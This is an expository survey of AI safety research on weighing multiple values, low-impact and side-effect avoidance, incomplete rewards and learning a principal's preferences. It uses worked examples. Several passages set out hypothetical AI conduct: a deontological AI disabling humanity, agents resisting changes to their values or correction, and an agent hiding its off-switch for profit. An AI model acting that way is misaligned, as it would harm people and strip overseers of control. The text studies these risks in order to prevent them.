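D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, questions whether we should rely on an AI's morals at all. He calls an AI morally aligned only if it can assess almost any action by a set of rules, the rules largely guide what it does, and they have a good claim to be called moral. He calls it safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans. An AI can have either property without the other. A rude and dishonest chatbot that talks only to a few researchers who don't mind its insults is safe but not morally aligned. An AI that sacrifices many human test subjects to maximise expected utility may follow its moral theory perfectly, but it isn't safe.

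He mainly argues against the hope that deontology, which judges acts by duties and permissions and not mainly by their consequences, would make an AI safe. Many deontologists think that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than those for benefiting them. As an invented example, suppose a typical life contains 90 units of pleasure and 30 of pain, and harm counts five times as much as benefit. Creating that life then scores 90 − 5 × 30 = −60, so having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this might expect people to use it to settle other planets and create vast numbers of new lives, which it would count as wrong. On some versions of the theory, it should prevent its own future wrongs even if that means committing a smaller wrong now, such as disabling humanity.

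Few deontologists would accept this conclusion. D'Alessandro thinks most people would take it as strong evidence against that version of their theory, but that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. This worry is strongest for an AI that reasons strictly from a few explicit principles. An AI that learned morality from people's judgements about many cases would probably learn that they regard human extinction as a disaster, and D'Alessandro's definition of moral alignment allows for such an AI.

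When safety and morality conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first. Human extinction is irreversible, whereas we can usually relax a safety measure later. We also can't be sure that the AI has the right moral principles, or even that there are any. Even if there are, we might still have good non-moral reasons to want humanity to survive. He doesn't claim that safety always comes first, and he thinks research on moral AI is worthwhile.

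D'Alessandro argues that adding absolute prohibitions on harm to an AI's moral rules would stop it from acting at all, much as a very high λ does, because nearly every action has some chance of causing serious harm. Allowing small risks requires a threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The AI also couldn't use the threshold to decide which of two forbidden actions is worse when it has to take one of them.

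For catastrophes, this approach has an advantage over sorting preferences from values, because nearly everyone both wants to avoid human extinction and thinks it would be morally bad. It helps much less with ordinary side effects. D'Alessandro deliberately leaves open what counts as "undue" harm and discusses only extreme cases. An agent that is safe in his sense could book Tom's table every Friday, since nobody is seriously harmed.

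## How can an agent weigh several values without ruining one of them?

When Tom's agent books a table, it has to consider his enjoyment of the food as well as his conscience. Suppose it scores each restaurant for enjoyment and for fairness to the waiters, with 0 meaning no better or worse than Tom eating at his desk. Restaurant A is decent on both counts and scores (3, 3). Restaurant B, where the owner keeps the tips, has superb food and scores (10, −1).

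An agent that adds up the scores gets 6 for A and 9 for B, so it books B. Tom could reverse this choice by multiplying the fairness score by any weight above 1.75. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one value still makes up for any loss on another. For example, if fairness counts double, A scores 9, but a restaurant with even better food and much worse treatment of its staff, at (40, −15), scores 10.

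Impact penalties have the same weakness, since the task reward minus λ times the deviation is a weighted sum. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert point out that research on low impact has typically used such sums. They work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each value and the designer chooses how to combine the rewards.

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the agent pick the compromise.

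### Protecting the lowest score

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the outcome whose lowest score is highest. Restaurant A's lowest score is 3 and B's is −1, so the agent books A, and no improvement in B's food could change that. But maximin ignores everything except the lowest score. It ranks (3, 3) above (2.9, 100), and it treats (3, 3) and (3, 10) as equally good. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, but it still ranks (3, 3) above (2.9, 100).

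A concave rule is less drastic. It passes each score through a curve that flattens as the score rises, so each extra unit counts for less, and then adds up the results. In 2020 Matthias Rolf proposed

U = −exp(−v₁) − exp(−v₂) − …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the scores. This gives A about −0.10 and B about −2.72, so the agent books A. B's fairness score alone contributes −2.72, and its enjoyment score can never contribute more than 0, so better food would not help B here either. Unlike maximin, the rule still counts improvements in every score, and it ranks (2.9, 100) above (3, 3).

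The ceiling also makes an agent nearly indifferent to large opportunities. In 2021, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, proposed several alternatives, of which the most successful treats gains and losses differently:

f(v) = ln(v + 1) if v is above 0, and 1 − exp(−v) otherwise

Under this split rule, losses count exponentially, while gains count logarithmically but without a ceiling. A scores 2.77 and B scores 0.68. Because gains have no ceiling, B would win if its food scored more than about 88. The food score B needs to win rises very steeply as its fairness score falls, reaching about 10⁶⁵ when fairness is −5.

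### Thresholds, priorities and slack

Another approach is to set a minimum. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested agents that put a low-impact score before the task. In the version that later researchers used for comparison, the agent first tries to raise this score to a threshold, then does the task as well as it can. If Tom sets a threshold of 0 for fairness, B fails and A passes. Extra fairness above the threshold makes no difference, so the agent would choose (3.1, 0) over (3, 3).

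A lexicographic order has no threshold. It compares outcomes on the most important value and considers the next value only if they tie, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If fairness is the most important value, an outcome that scores 3.01 on fairness and 0 on the other value beats one that scores 3 on fairness and 10 on the other. Exact ties are rare, so the less important value hardly ever affects the choice.

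Designers who rank values by priority often add a tolerance, so that two outcomes count as tied if they are close enough on the more important value. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which comes from another area of machine learning, explains that ranking is simple and avoids largely arbitrary weights, but that somebody has to choose the tolerance, and that for some sets of objectives no complete order seems natural.

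A tolerance can also make an agent's choices circular. Suppose fairness comes first with a tolerance of 1, and the options, scored as (enjoyment, fairness), are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The agent prefers (2, 0) to (1, 1) because they are close enough on fairness and (2, 0) is more enjoyable. It prefers (1, 1) to (0, 2) for the same reason. But it prefers (0, 2) to (2, 0), because their fairness scores differ by 2, which is more than the tolerance.

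An agent can avoid this circle by measuring the tolerance from the best available option. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses this method, ranking the task first and side effects second. The agent works out the best result it can expect on the task. It then considers every policy that falls short of that result by no more than a set amount, called the slack, and picks the one with the least severe side effects.

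For example, suppose a car can reach its destination in 10 minutes and splash six pedestrians, in 14 minutes and splash one, or in 20 minutes and splash nobody. If it is allowed a slack of 5 minutes beyond the fastest time, it takes the 14-minute route. With no slack, it takes the fastest. The agent learns the penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration. The method reduced side effects in tests, but Saisubramanian and colleagues found that different kinds of feedback led to different biases in what the agent identified as a side effect.

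Slack limits how much of the task the agent gives up, but it doesn't limit the damage the agent does. If every route under 15 minutes endangered somebody's life, the car would still take one of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept in their review of the field that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects because it puts the task first.

A slack also differs from a threshold in that it is set relative to the best achievable result. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of asking to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. If the fastest route takes 40 minutes, this slack allows 48, whereas a threshold of 30 minutes would be impossible to meet.

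*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a method for training an agent on objectives ranked by priority. The agent first improves on the most important objective, then on the next one, as long as it does no worse on the first. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) shows the effect of slack, which lets an agent do somewhat worse on a higher-priority objective in order to do better on a lower one. In a real home, a robot had to reach a goal, monitor something on the way and avoid an area. When monitoring came first with no slack, the robot incurred a penalty for the area it was meant to avoid, but with some slack it went around.

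The table applies these rules to Tom's two restaurants.

| Rule | A (3, 3) | B (10, −1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 6 | 9 | B |
| Maximin | 3 | −1 | A |
| Sum of −exp(−v) | −0.10 | −2.72 | A |
| Split rule | 2.77 | 0.68 | A |
| Fairness of at least 0, then enjoyment | Passes | Fails | A |
| Enjoyment first, with a slack of 5 | Too far below the best | Best | B |
| Enjoyment first, with a slack of 7 | Just within the slack | Best | A |

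### Bottles, doors and boxes

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) compared several of these rules in four gridworlds designed by Vamplew and colleagues. The agent received one reward for its task and another for low impact. A third score, hidden from the agent, measured what the designer really wanted.

In two of the gridworlds, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and sometimes drops one when it is holding two. Dropped bottles break in one version, while in the other the agent can pick them up again. In the third, the agent can take a shortcut through some doors and should close them behind it. In the fourth, called Sokoban, it should avoid pushing a box into a corner. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score during training,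 then the score afterwards.

| Gridworld | Weighted sum | Threshold | Split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5, then 27.4 | 1.8, then 36.0 | 6.5, then 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8, then 43.7 | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.0, then 43.6 |
| Doors | −0.5, then 25.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 | 4.4, then 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0, then −4.0 | 10.8, then 40.0 | −10.3, then 4.4 |

A weighted sum gives the wrong answer in the doors example. The agent loses 2 units of task reward if it takes the two extra steps to close the doors, but only 1 unit of low-impact reward if it leaves them open, so the sum favours leaving them open. The split rule favours closing them. Because the agent already gets over 40 units for reaching the goal, losing 2 units of task reward lowers its score by only about 0.04 (ln 46 − ln 44), while losing 1 unit of low-impact reward lowers it by 1.72.

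With breakable bottles, the agents using the threshold and the split rule ended up behaving equally well, but the threshold agent made more mistakes while learning. Early in training, it sometimes picked up two bottles and then got stuck, because it could not put one down and any move towards the goal risked dropping one. The split rule always gives some weight to the task. Mistakes during training matter for an agent that has to learn in the real world, because the damage can be permanent.

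Smith and colleagues also tested whether the split rule's smoothness was responsible, by rounding the low-impact values before applying it. With breakable bottles, the average training score was 6.6 when they rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.1 when they rounded to whole numbers, and 1.4 when they rounded to the nearest hundred. Vamplew and colleagues had found a related problem with non-linear rules, which can interact badly with errors in the agent's estimates. For example, when an estimate is close to a threshold, a small error can change which action the agent picks.

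The results for Sokoban are harder to interpret. In the 2021 workshop paper, the split rule scored 11.1 during training, slightly above the threshold's 10.9. In the later paper it scored −10.3, and its final average of 4.4 suggests that it trapped the box in about four runs out of five. With the low-impact reward multiplied by ten, the rule reached the best possible score. It may therefore work well in Sokoban, but only when the rewards are suitably scaled.

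Another experiment tested how the rules respond to a large opportunity. An agent had to collect food and drink, and collecting one used up the other. With a simple sum, the agent neglected one of them, while Rolf's rule and the split rule both made it alternate. The researchers then added gold, which never ran down, and raised its value to sixteen times the original. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent collected gold for 40 steps with Rolf's rule and 258 with the split rule.

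Smith and colleagues regard this as a good trade, because the agent gained a lot of gold for a small loss of food and drink. That seems fair in the simulation, but the agent's running totals for food and drink were slightly negative. A person who ate a little less than she needed every week would eventually starve, however rich she became.

### The choice of units

Suppose Tom's agent is choosing between two other restaurants that score (3, 1) and (1, 3). Under Rolf's rule they tie, at about −0.42. If we measure fairness on a scale with twice as many points, the same restaurants score (3, 2) and (1, 6). The rule then gives them about −0.19 and −0.37, so the agent books the first. If the scale instead has half as many points as the original, they score (3, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), and the agent books the second.

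A simple sum depends on units too, but in the opposite direction. Doubling the fairness scores gives totals of 5 and 7, so the agent books the fairer restaurant. Under the concave rule, doubling makes both places look fair enough, and the low enjoyment score becomes the more urgent problem. A designer who is used to weighted sums might double the fairness scores to make the agent care more about fairness, and get the reverse. (With negative scores, doubling does make the agent more careful, because it magnifies the losses.)

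The same thing happened in the gridworld with the doors when the researchers divided the low-impact reward by ten. The agent with the threshold started leaving the doors open because its threshold was set for the old units, but the split rule still worked. Dividing the reward by a hundred made every agent leave the doors open.

Smith and colleagues suggest rescaling each value so that its scores are on average 1 unit from zero. This would remove accidental differences between scales, but the average depends on which outcomes the designer includes. If Tom's agent learns about fairness only from good employers, it will treat small differences in fairness between them as large. A strict lexicographic order avoids the problem, because changing the units never changes which of two scores is higher.

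### When one value can veto everything

Rules that protect the lowest score, such as maximin, can paralyse an agent that has many values to protect. Suppose each action has an independent 5% chance of harming each value. About 90% of actions would then harm neither of two values, but only about 8% would harm none of fifty. Doing nothing also harms none, so maximin ranks it above the other 92% or so. Smith and colleagues expect that an agent with dozens of objectives would choose to do nothing most of the time.

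A concave rule prevents one value from dominating through huge gains, but a value with huge losses can still dominate. The value that is easiest to damage then controls almost every decision. If one of Tom's fifty values is quiet, and its score drops below zero whenever anybody makes a sound, his agent can't book a restaurant.

A concave rule, unlike maximin, lets many gains outweigh a loss. Under Rolf's rule, each value can add at most 1 to the total compared with doing nothing, while a score of −2 subtracts about 6.4. Outweighing that loss therefore takes gains in at least seven other values, and outweighing a score of −5 takes gains in at least 148. This makes the agent less likely to freeze than it would be under maximin, but enough small gains can still outweigh a serious loss.

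Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a human when an action is acceptable under a simple sum of its scores but not under the agent's concave rule, and no other usable plan is available. For example, an action that scores (5, 5, 5, 5, −2) has a sum of 18, but under Rolf's rule it gets −7.4, compared with −5 for doing nothing. If doing nothing is best under both rules, the agent doesn't need to ask. The proposal seems sensible, though it would catch only problems that show up in the scores.

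### Fixed lists of values

All these rules assume that somebody has listed the values. A designer could start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, which includes self-direction, hedonism and security. But a capable agent that pursues a fixed list has a reason to resist any change to it, because the change would lead to worse results by the current list. Few of us would want to live by a list written two hundred years ago, and our descendants may feel the same about ours.

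One reply is that a long list of values is at least safer than a single value, because people care about many things and overlapping entries leave fewer gaps. A designer could also make the entries abstract enough for the agent to keep learning what they require. After two centuries, "security" would probably still be more useful than a rule about locking doors. But the more abstract an entry is, the more the agent has to interpret it. Smith and colleagues worry that an instruction as vague as "fulfil human preferences" would leave an agent too much room to redefine its own goal, and they think several fixed objectives might prevent this.

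Designers could also specify how the agent measures what people want, such as by what they say and choose, instead of specifying the values themselves. The agent could then follow people as their values changed, although it would still be stuck with the chosen measures. Or designers could list safety properties, such as being easy to understand and letting people correct the agent or switch it off. An agent that lets people correct it is much less likely to lock anything in.

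Even then, the agent has to weigh these properties against its task. If it also aims to increase economic output, and its rule sets no ceiling on economic gains, a large enough profit could outweigh people's ability to switch it off. A ceiling or an absolute constraint would prevent that tradeoff, but a constraint needs careful wording, because an agent that must not stop anybody from pressing the off-switch might still hide the switch.

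### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Any rule that gives each outcome a single number implies that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this is a mistake about values. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she argues that two options can also be "on a par".

Suppose you can't decide whether to give to Oxfam or the Against Malaria Foundation, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. But you might find the choice just as hard even if the malaria charity could provide a hundred more mosquito nets. The two options are still comparable, since people seem to choose rationally between such things all the time. Options like these are "on a par", which means that they are very different in kind and each is better in some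 respects, but overall they are in the same range.

Chang argues that a choice can be hard even when we aren't missing any information about the options. You may know everything relevant about how two teas taste to you right now and still find neither tastier, even after one is slightly improved. Others suggest that "better" is just vague in such cases. Chang replies that we can settle a vague case by stipulation or a coin toss, which would be a terrible way to decide whether to take a child into care. This reply is less convincing than the tea example, because a vague question can still be too important to settle by coin toss.

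The rules above cannot represent parity. Under Rolf's rule, the restaurants at (3, 1) and (1, 3) tie, and raising the first one's enjoyment score to 3.01 makes it win. A designer could get closer to Chang's view by using a range of weights. Suppose fairness can count for between half and twice as much as enjoyment. The first restaurant then scores 3.5 and the second 2.5 at the low end of the range, and they score 5 and 7 at the high end, so neither is better across the whole range. That is still true if the first one's enjoyment score rises to 3.2. Chang might not accept this as an account of parity, but the agent could use it to identify hard choices.

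According to Chang, a person facing a hard choice can commit to an option, which creates a new reason to prefer it, or drift into one without committing. She argues that a machine should flag such choices and leave them to people. In her example, a hiring program finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other more creative and better in a team. If the hiring committee commits to productivity, the program raises the weight of productivity just enough to put the first candidate ahead, and uses the new weight from then on. If the committee merely drifts towards that candidate, the program records the choice but still treats similar cases as hard.

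She insists that the commitment has to be real. Even a program that could predict the commitment perfectly should not adjust the weights in advance, because nothing makes productivity more important until the committee commits. This argument depends on her view that people can create reasons by committing themselves. Someone who rejects that view could still want the committee to decide, since its members have to work with whoever they hire.

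Asking the person is more practical for hiring decisions than for choosing where to have lunch. If Tom's agent consulted him about every pair of restaurants that were on a par, he would be better off booking the table himself.

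## How much must an agent know about its principal, and how can it find out?

An agent that never consulted Tom could easily act against his values. How much it needs to learn about them depends partly on how much damage it could do without that knowledge.

### What one missing value can cost

The garden robot killed the roses because its reward left them out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, works out when such an omission is harmful. Their model assumes limited resources and a principal who is better off the more she has of each of L attributes, but the reward includes only J of them. J can be as high as L − 1, so a reward that covers 99 of a person's 100 values is still incomplete.

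Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles in a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

This may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it does:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad for the principal.
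- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, the principal is eventually worse off whichever method the agent uses, and she can lose more when the omitted attribute can fall lower. The first condition typically holds in worlds where each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit than the one before, or requires giving up more of the other attributes.

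Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the reward includes only revenue and engagement. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes that the system lowers diversity and well-being equally.

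| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer has the best result the constraint allows midway, but by the end she is worse off than before she switched the system on.

### Holding things constant and checking in

One remedy in the paper is for the agent to leave unchanged every attribute that its reward omits. Any increase in its reward is then a real gain for the principal. Impact measures aim at something similar. However, the agent would have to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed, and it might achieve very little. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room to increase the sum of revenue and engagement, so the system would change nothing.

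The other remedy is for the principal to check on the agent regularly and change its reward or turn it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a sufficiently destructive agent could ruin diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before her first check. In the worst case, she does best to turn the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one that its reward includes.

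With this assumption, small steps make the principal better off if the reward contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of attribute i, U is the designer's utility and C measures resource use. Sensitivity is therefore the extra utility she gets per unit of resources spent on that attribute. In the example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Her reward was right at first, and her mistake was keeping it after all four attributes had reached 5.

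Combining the two remedies works best. In each round, the reward contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant. In the example, the first round could trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. The second round does the same with well-being and engagement, which raises utility to its maximum of 20. The designer has to describe only two attributes at a time, but she has to know which two to pick. She also has to react faster than the agent changes the world, and the agent must not stop her from changing its reward.

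Employers face a similar problem, since no contract can cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI researchers should likewise expect rewards to be incomplete and design for that. It borrows techniques from economics such as planned renegotiation, in which the parties sign an incomplete contract and expect to revise it once they know more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same comparison and adds that agents in economic models may also drift away from what the principal wants when they optimise what she can measure.

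### Acting before the principal has explained

If the principal is going to revise the reward, the agent can prepare for this. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an agent that knows how probable each candidate reward function is, but not which one is true. It can learn nothing more about this until the principal tells it, at a random moment.

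Their result follows in three steps. Suppose first that the principal speaks at step t and the true reward function is R. From then on the agent acts optimally, so its discounted total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV\*(sₜ)

where V\*(sₜ) is the most it can get from state sₜ onwards when it knows R.

The second step is to average over the candidates for R. Before step t, the agent has to act the same way whichever candidate is true, so we can replace R with the average reward function R̄. After step t, it can adapt to the true candidate, so we instead average the best achievable value under each candidate, which gives E[V\*(sₜ)].

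Finally, we average over t. If the principal speaks with probability p at each step, the agent is still waiting after i steps with probability (1 − p)ⁱ. Collecting the terms for each state shows that the agent should act as if its reward were

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V\*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the agent's best guess at what the principal wants, and the second is its ability to do whatever she turns out to want. The sooner she is likely to speak, the more the second term counts.

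Suppose an agent clearing an attic finds a box of old letters. It thinks there is an even chance that the principal wants to keep them, in which case having them is worth 10 a day to her. Otherwise she would like the space, and having the box gone is worth 12 a day. On average, keeping the box is worth 5 a day and throwing it out is worth 6, so an agent that followed its best guess would throw it out.

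But the agent can throw the letters out later, and it can't get them back. With γ = 0.9 per day, an agent that has the box when the principal speaks can achieve 100 if she wants the letters and 108 if she doesn't (it loses one day before the box is gone), or 104 on average. An agent that has already thrown it out gets 0 or 120, an average of 60. Keeping the box is therefore better when

5(1 − p) + 104p > 6(1 − p) + 60p

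which is true when p is above 1/45. Even a 3% chance each day that she will say what she wants is enough reason to wait.

Turner and colleagues used this model to test attainable utility preservation in two of the earlier gridworlds, one with a box that the agent can push into a corner and one with a person it can bump into. They compared it with an ordinary agent that optimised only the task reward. After each agent had acted for ten steps, the researchers calculated how well it could do if it then learned the true reward.

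| True reward | Advantage of the cautious agent, box | Advantage of the cautious agent, person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions | Better in 78% of cases, 15.59 on average | Better in 49% of cases, 1.22 on average |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The numbers in the second row are large partly because the discount factor is 0.996, so a penalty of 2 at every step adds up to 500. They are also unsurprising, because the designers of attainable utility preservation built it to pass these tests. In the last row, the cautious agent lost very little when the principal turned out to want the box in the corner or the person bumped, because it could still do either. With random rewards, though, caution made almost no difference on average in the gridworld with the person, and the researchers don't know why.

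This model explains why an ignorant agent should keep its options open, but someone still has to say which reward functions are plausible for the principal, and the researchers accept that this is hard. If the agent assigned zero probability to her wanting the letters, it would throw them out on the first day. The researchers also warn that an agent that values its own future abilities might prevent people from correcting it.

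### Asking a few good questions

The agent in the attic could ask about the letters, but asking about every object would be tiresome, so it has to choose its questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a 2018 conference paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, divides the features of the environment into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and that it must not change the locked ones. It treats the unknown features as locked until the principal says otherwise.

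Suppose a robot has to switch off a boiler and knows these routes:

| Route | Time | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 4 minutes | Dirties the carpet |
| Through the side door, moving a box | 6 minutes | Moves the box, opens the door |
| Through the side door, around the box | 9 minutes | Opens the door |
| The long way round | 12 minutes | Nothing |

The robot could also move a bookcase. To find out which features are worth asking about, it first plans as if it may change everything, and it would then cross the carpet. If it may not change the carpet, it would move the box and open the door. If it may not move the box either, it would only open the door, and if it may not open the door, it would go the long way round. No best plan involves moving the bookcase, so the robot has no reason to ask about it. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's own example, which has four relevant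 features, their algorithm needed to plan for only five of the sixteen possible combinations.

Suppose the robot may ask about only two features. For each pair, it works out the regret, which is the time it would lose compared with asking about the best pair. It then chooses the pair whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| The robot asks about | Regret if only the carpet is free | If only the box and door are free | If only the door is free | Largest regret |
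|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Box and door | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. If the answer to both is no, it takes the long way round, so a badly chosen question wastes time but never causes a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. The method always found the best question by this standard, and it was faster than checking every combination of relevant features. A greedy method, which starts with whatever the most attractive plans would change, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, and it shrank when the user was almost certain to say no or yes.

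Their robot starts with a route it knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, considers a robot without one. This robot tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible on average.

The safety guarantee depends on the list of features. If the robot represents the carpet only by its position, it will never ask whether it may get the carpet dirty. The robot that spilled the bathwater would have had the same problem, since few designers would include a feature for whose bath the water came from. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much the principal minds. She might accept a dirty carpet to save an hour but not to save eight minutes. Zhang and colleagues do allow for some conditions, such as permission to open a door if the robot closes it again before it finishes.

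### Learning from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that a robot arriving in a home can find evidence of what people want in the state of the home, because they have already been acting there for some time. A guest makes a similar inference from a row of shoes by the front door, and usually takes off their own without asking.

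Suppose there is a vase in the middle of a room, and Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she might have had an even chance of knocking it over each time, so it would have survived with probability 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. If she did care, and avoided it 99% of the time, it would have survived with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. An intact vase is therefore about 900 times as likely if she cares about it.

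The algorithm does this for whole histories. It assumes that Alice usually, though not always, picks the better action, and considers all the ways she could have acted before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of the histories that end in the state that the robot sees:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history ending in s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state when the robot arrives, and θ is a set of reward weights on features such as "number of broken vases". The algorithm searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable, and the robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and its task reward.

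Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small gridworlds.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for differing from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples, with no stated task | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward says so | Pass | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Pass |
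| Train needs a battery, and the task reward doesn't say so | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the train test, the agent that tried to keep everything unchanged broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. In the battery tests, both impact penalties discouraged the agent from using up a battery. The inferred preferences favoured using one, because one battery was already missing and the train was still running. But the algorithm also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, since it couldn't distinguish this from her wanting the train to run. That mistake did no harm here, but an agent with a different task might throw her batteries away.

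The method failed with the distant vase because Alice would never have walked near it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting position, the algorithm also considered histories in which she passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

The algorithm also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still tends to learn what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants things done. For example, two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest that she likes apples, while two after a whole day suggest that she doesn't care much about them.

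Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, including that the robot knows how its environment works and that designers have written the robot's list of features by hand. The method also misses preferences that people never had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the air, which was there without anyone's effort.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as if people had chosen it from all the states it might have been in. In its example, a robot can reach its goal along a paved path or across a spotless carpet. The robot can infer that people have avoided the carpet and that it should too. This guess is sensible, though the carpet might just be new. If the inference conflicts with the task, Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask Alice about the conflict, which would also settle whether the carpet is new.

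### Learning from feedback

Some damage becomes obvious only after an agent has started work. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) study agents that begin with no knowledge of their side effects and use feedback to learn a penalty for each one. As in their earlier work, the agent then minimises the total penalty without letting its task result fall by more than the allowed slack.

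They also give a way to calculate how much slack the agent needs. The agent finds the best result it can achieve on its task, then the best result it can achieve without any action that causes a side effect. The difference is the smallest slack that avoids all damage. If the agent can't complete its task without a harmful action, no amount of slack is enough.

In one test environment, a car moves through a grid at a cost of 1 per square at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carries a separate penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose the car has to cross twenty squares, four of which have puddles, two of them with pedestrians nearby. Driving fast all the way costs 20 and incurs a penalty of 30. Slowing down for all four puddles costs 24 and incurs no penalty, so the car needs a slack of 4 to avoid the penalty entirely.

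How well the car does also depends on what people tell it. An exact penalty for each action is ideal but unrealistic. With strict approval, a person rejects every harmful action, and the car gives them all the same penalty. With lenient approval, they reject only the severe ones. In this example, the remaining damage would be:

| Feedback | Slack of 2 | Slack of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | 10 | 0 |
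| Strict approval | 10 to 20 | 0 |
| Lenient approval | 10 | 10 |

With a slack of 2, the car can slow down for only two puddles. After strict approval it doesn't know which two matter most, so it may slow down for the empty pavements and soak both pedestrians. After lenient approval it protects the pedestrians but never learns that the other puddles matter.

A person can also watch the agent and correct it, or demonstrate the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested all these types of feedback on the driving task and on a box-pushing task in which the agent may dirty a rug. Corrections required the fewest examples, because each one includes an acceptable action, but somebody has to watch the agent constantly. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced damage substantially after 500 examples, while lenient approval did less well.

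Adding demonstrations didn't always help. The agent assumed that its own plan was harmful wherever it differed from what the person did. This seems likely to produce false alarms, since a person may turn left out of habit when turning right would have been fine. The agent also learned nothing about places the person never went, which is the problem of the distant vase again.

An agent can also learn by trying random actions and observing the penalties. The researchers tested agents that did this 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. They recommend training in a simulator when exploring the real world would be risky, as for a self-driving car learning about pedestrians.

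### Changing the room instead of the agent

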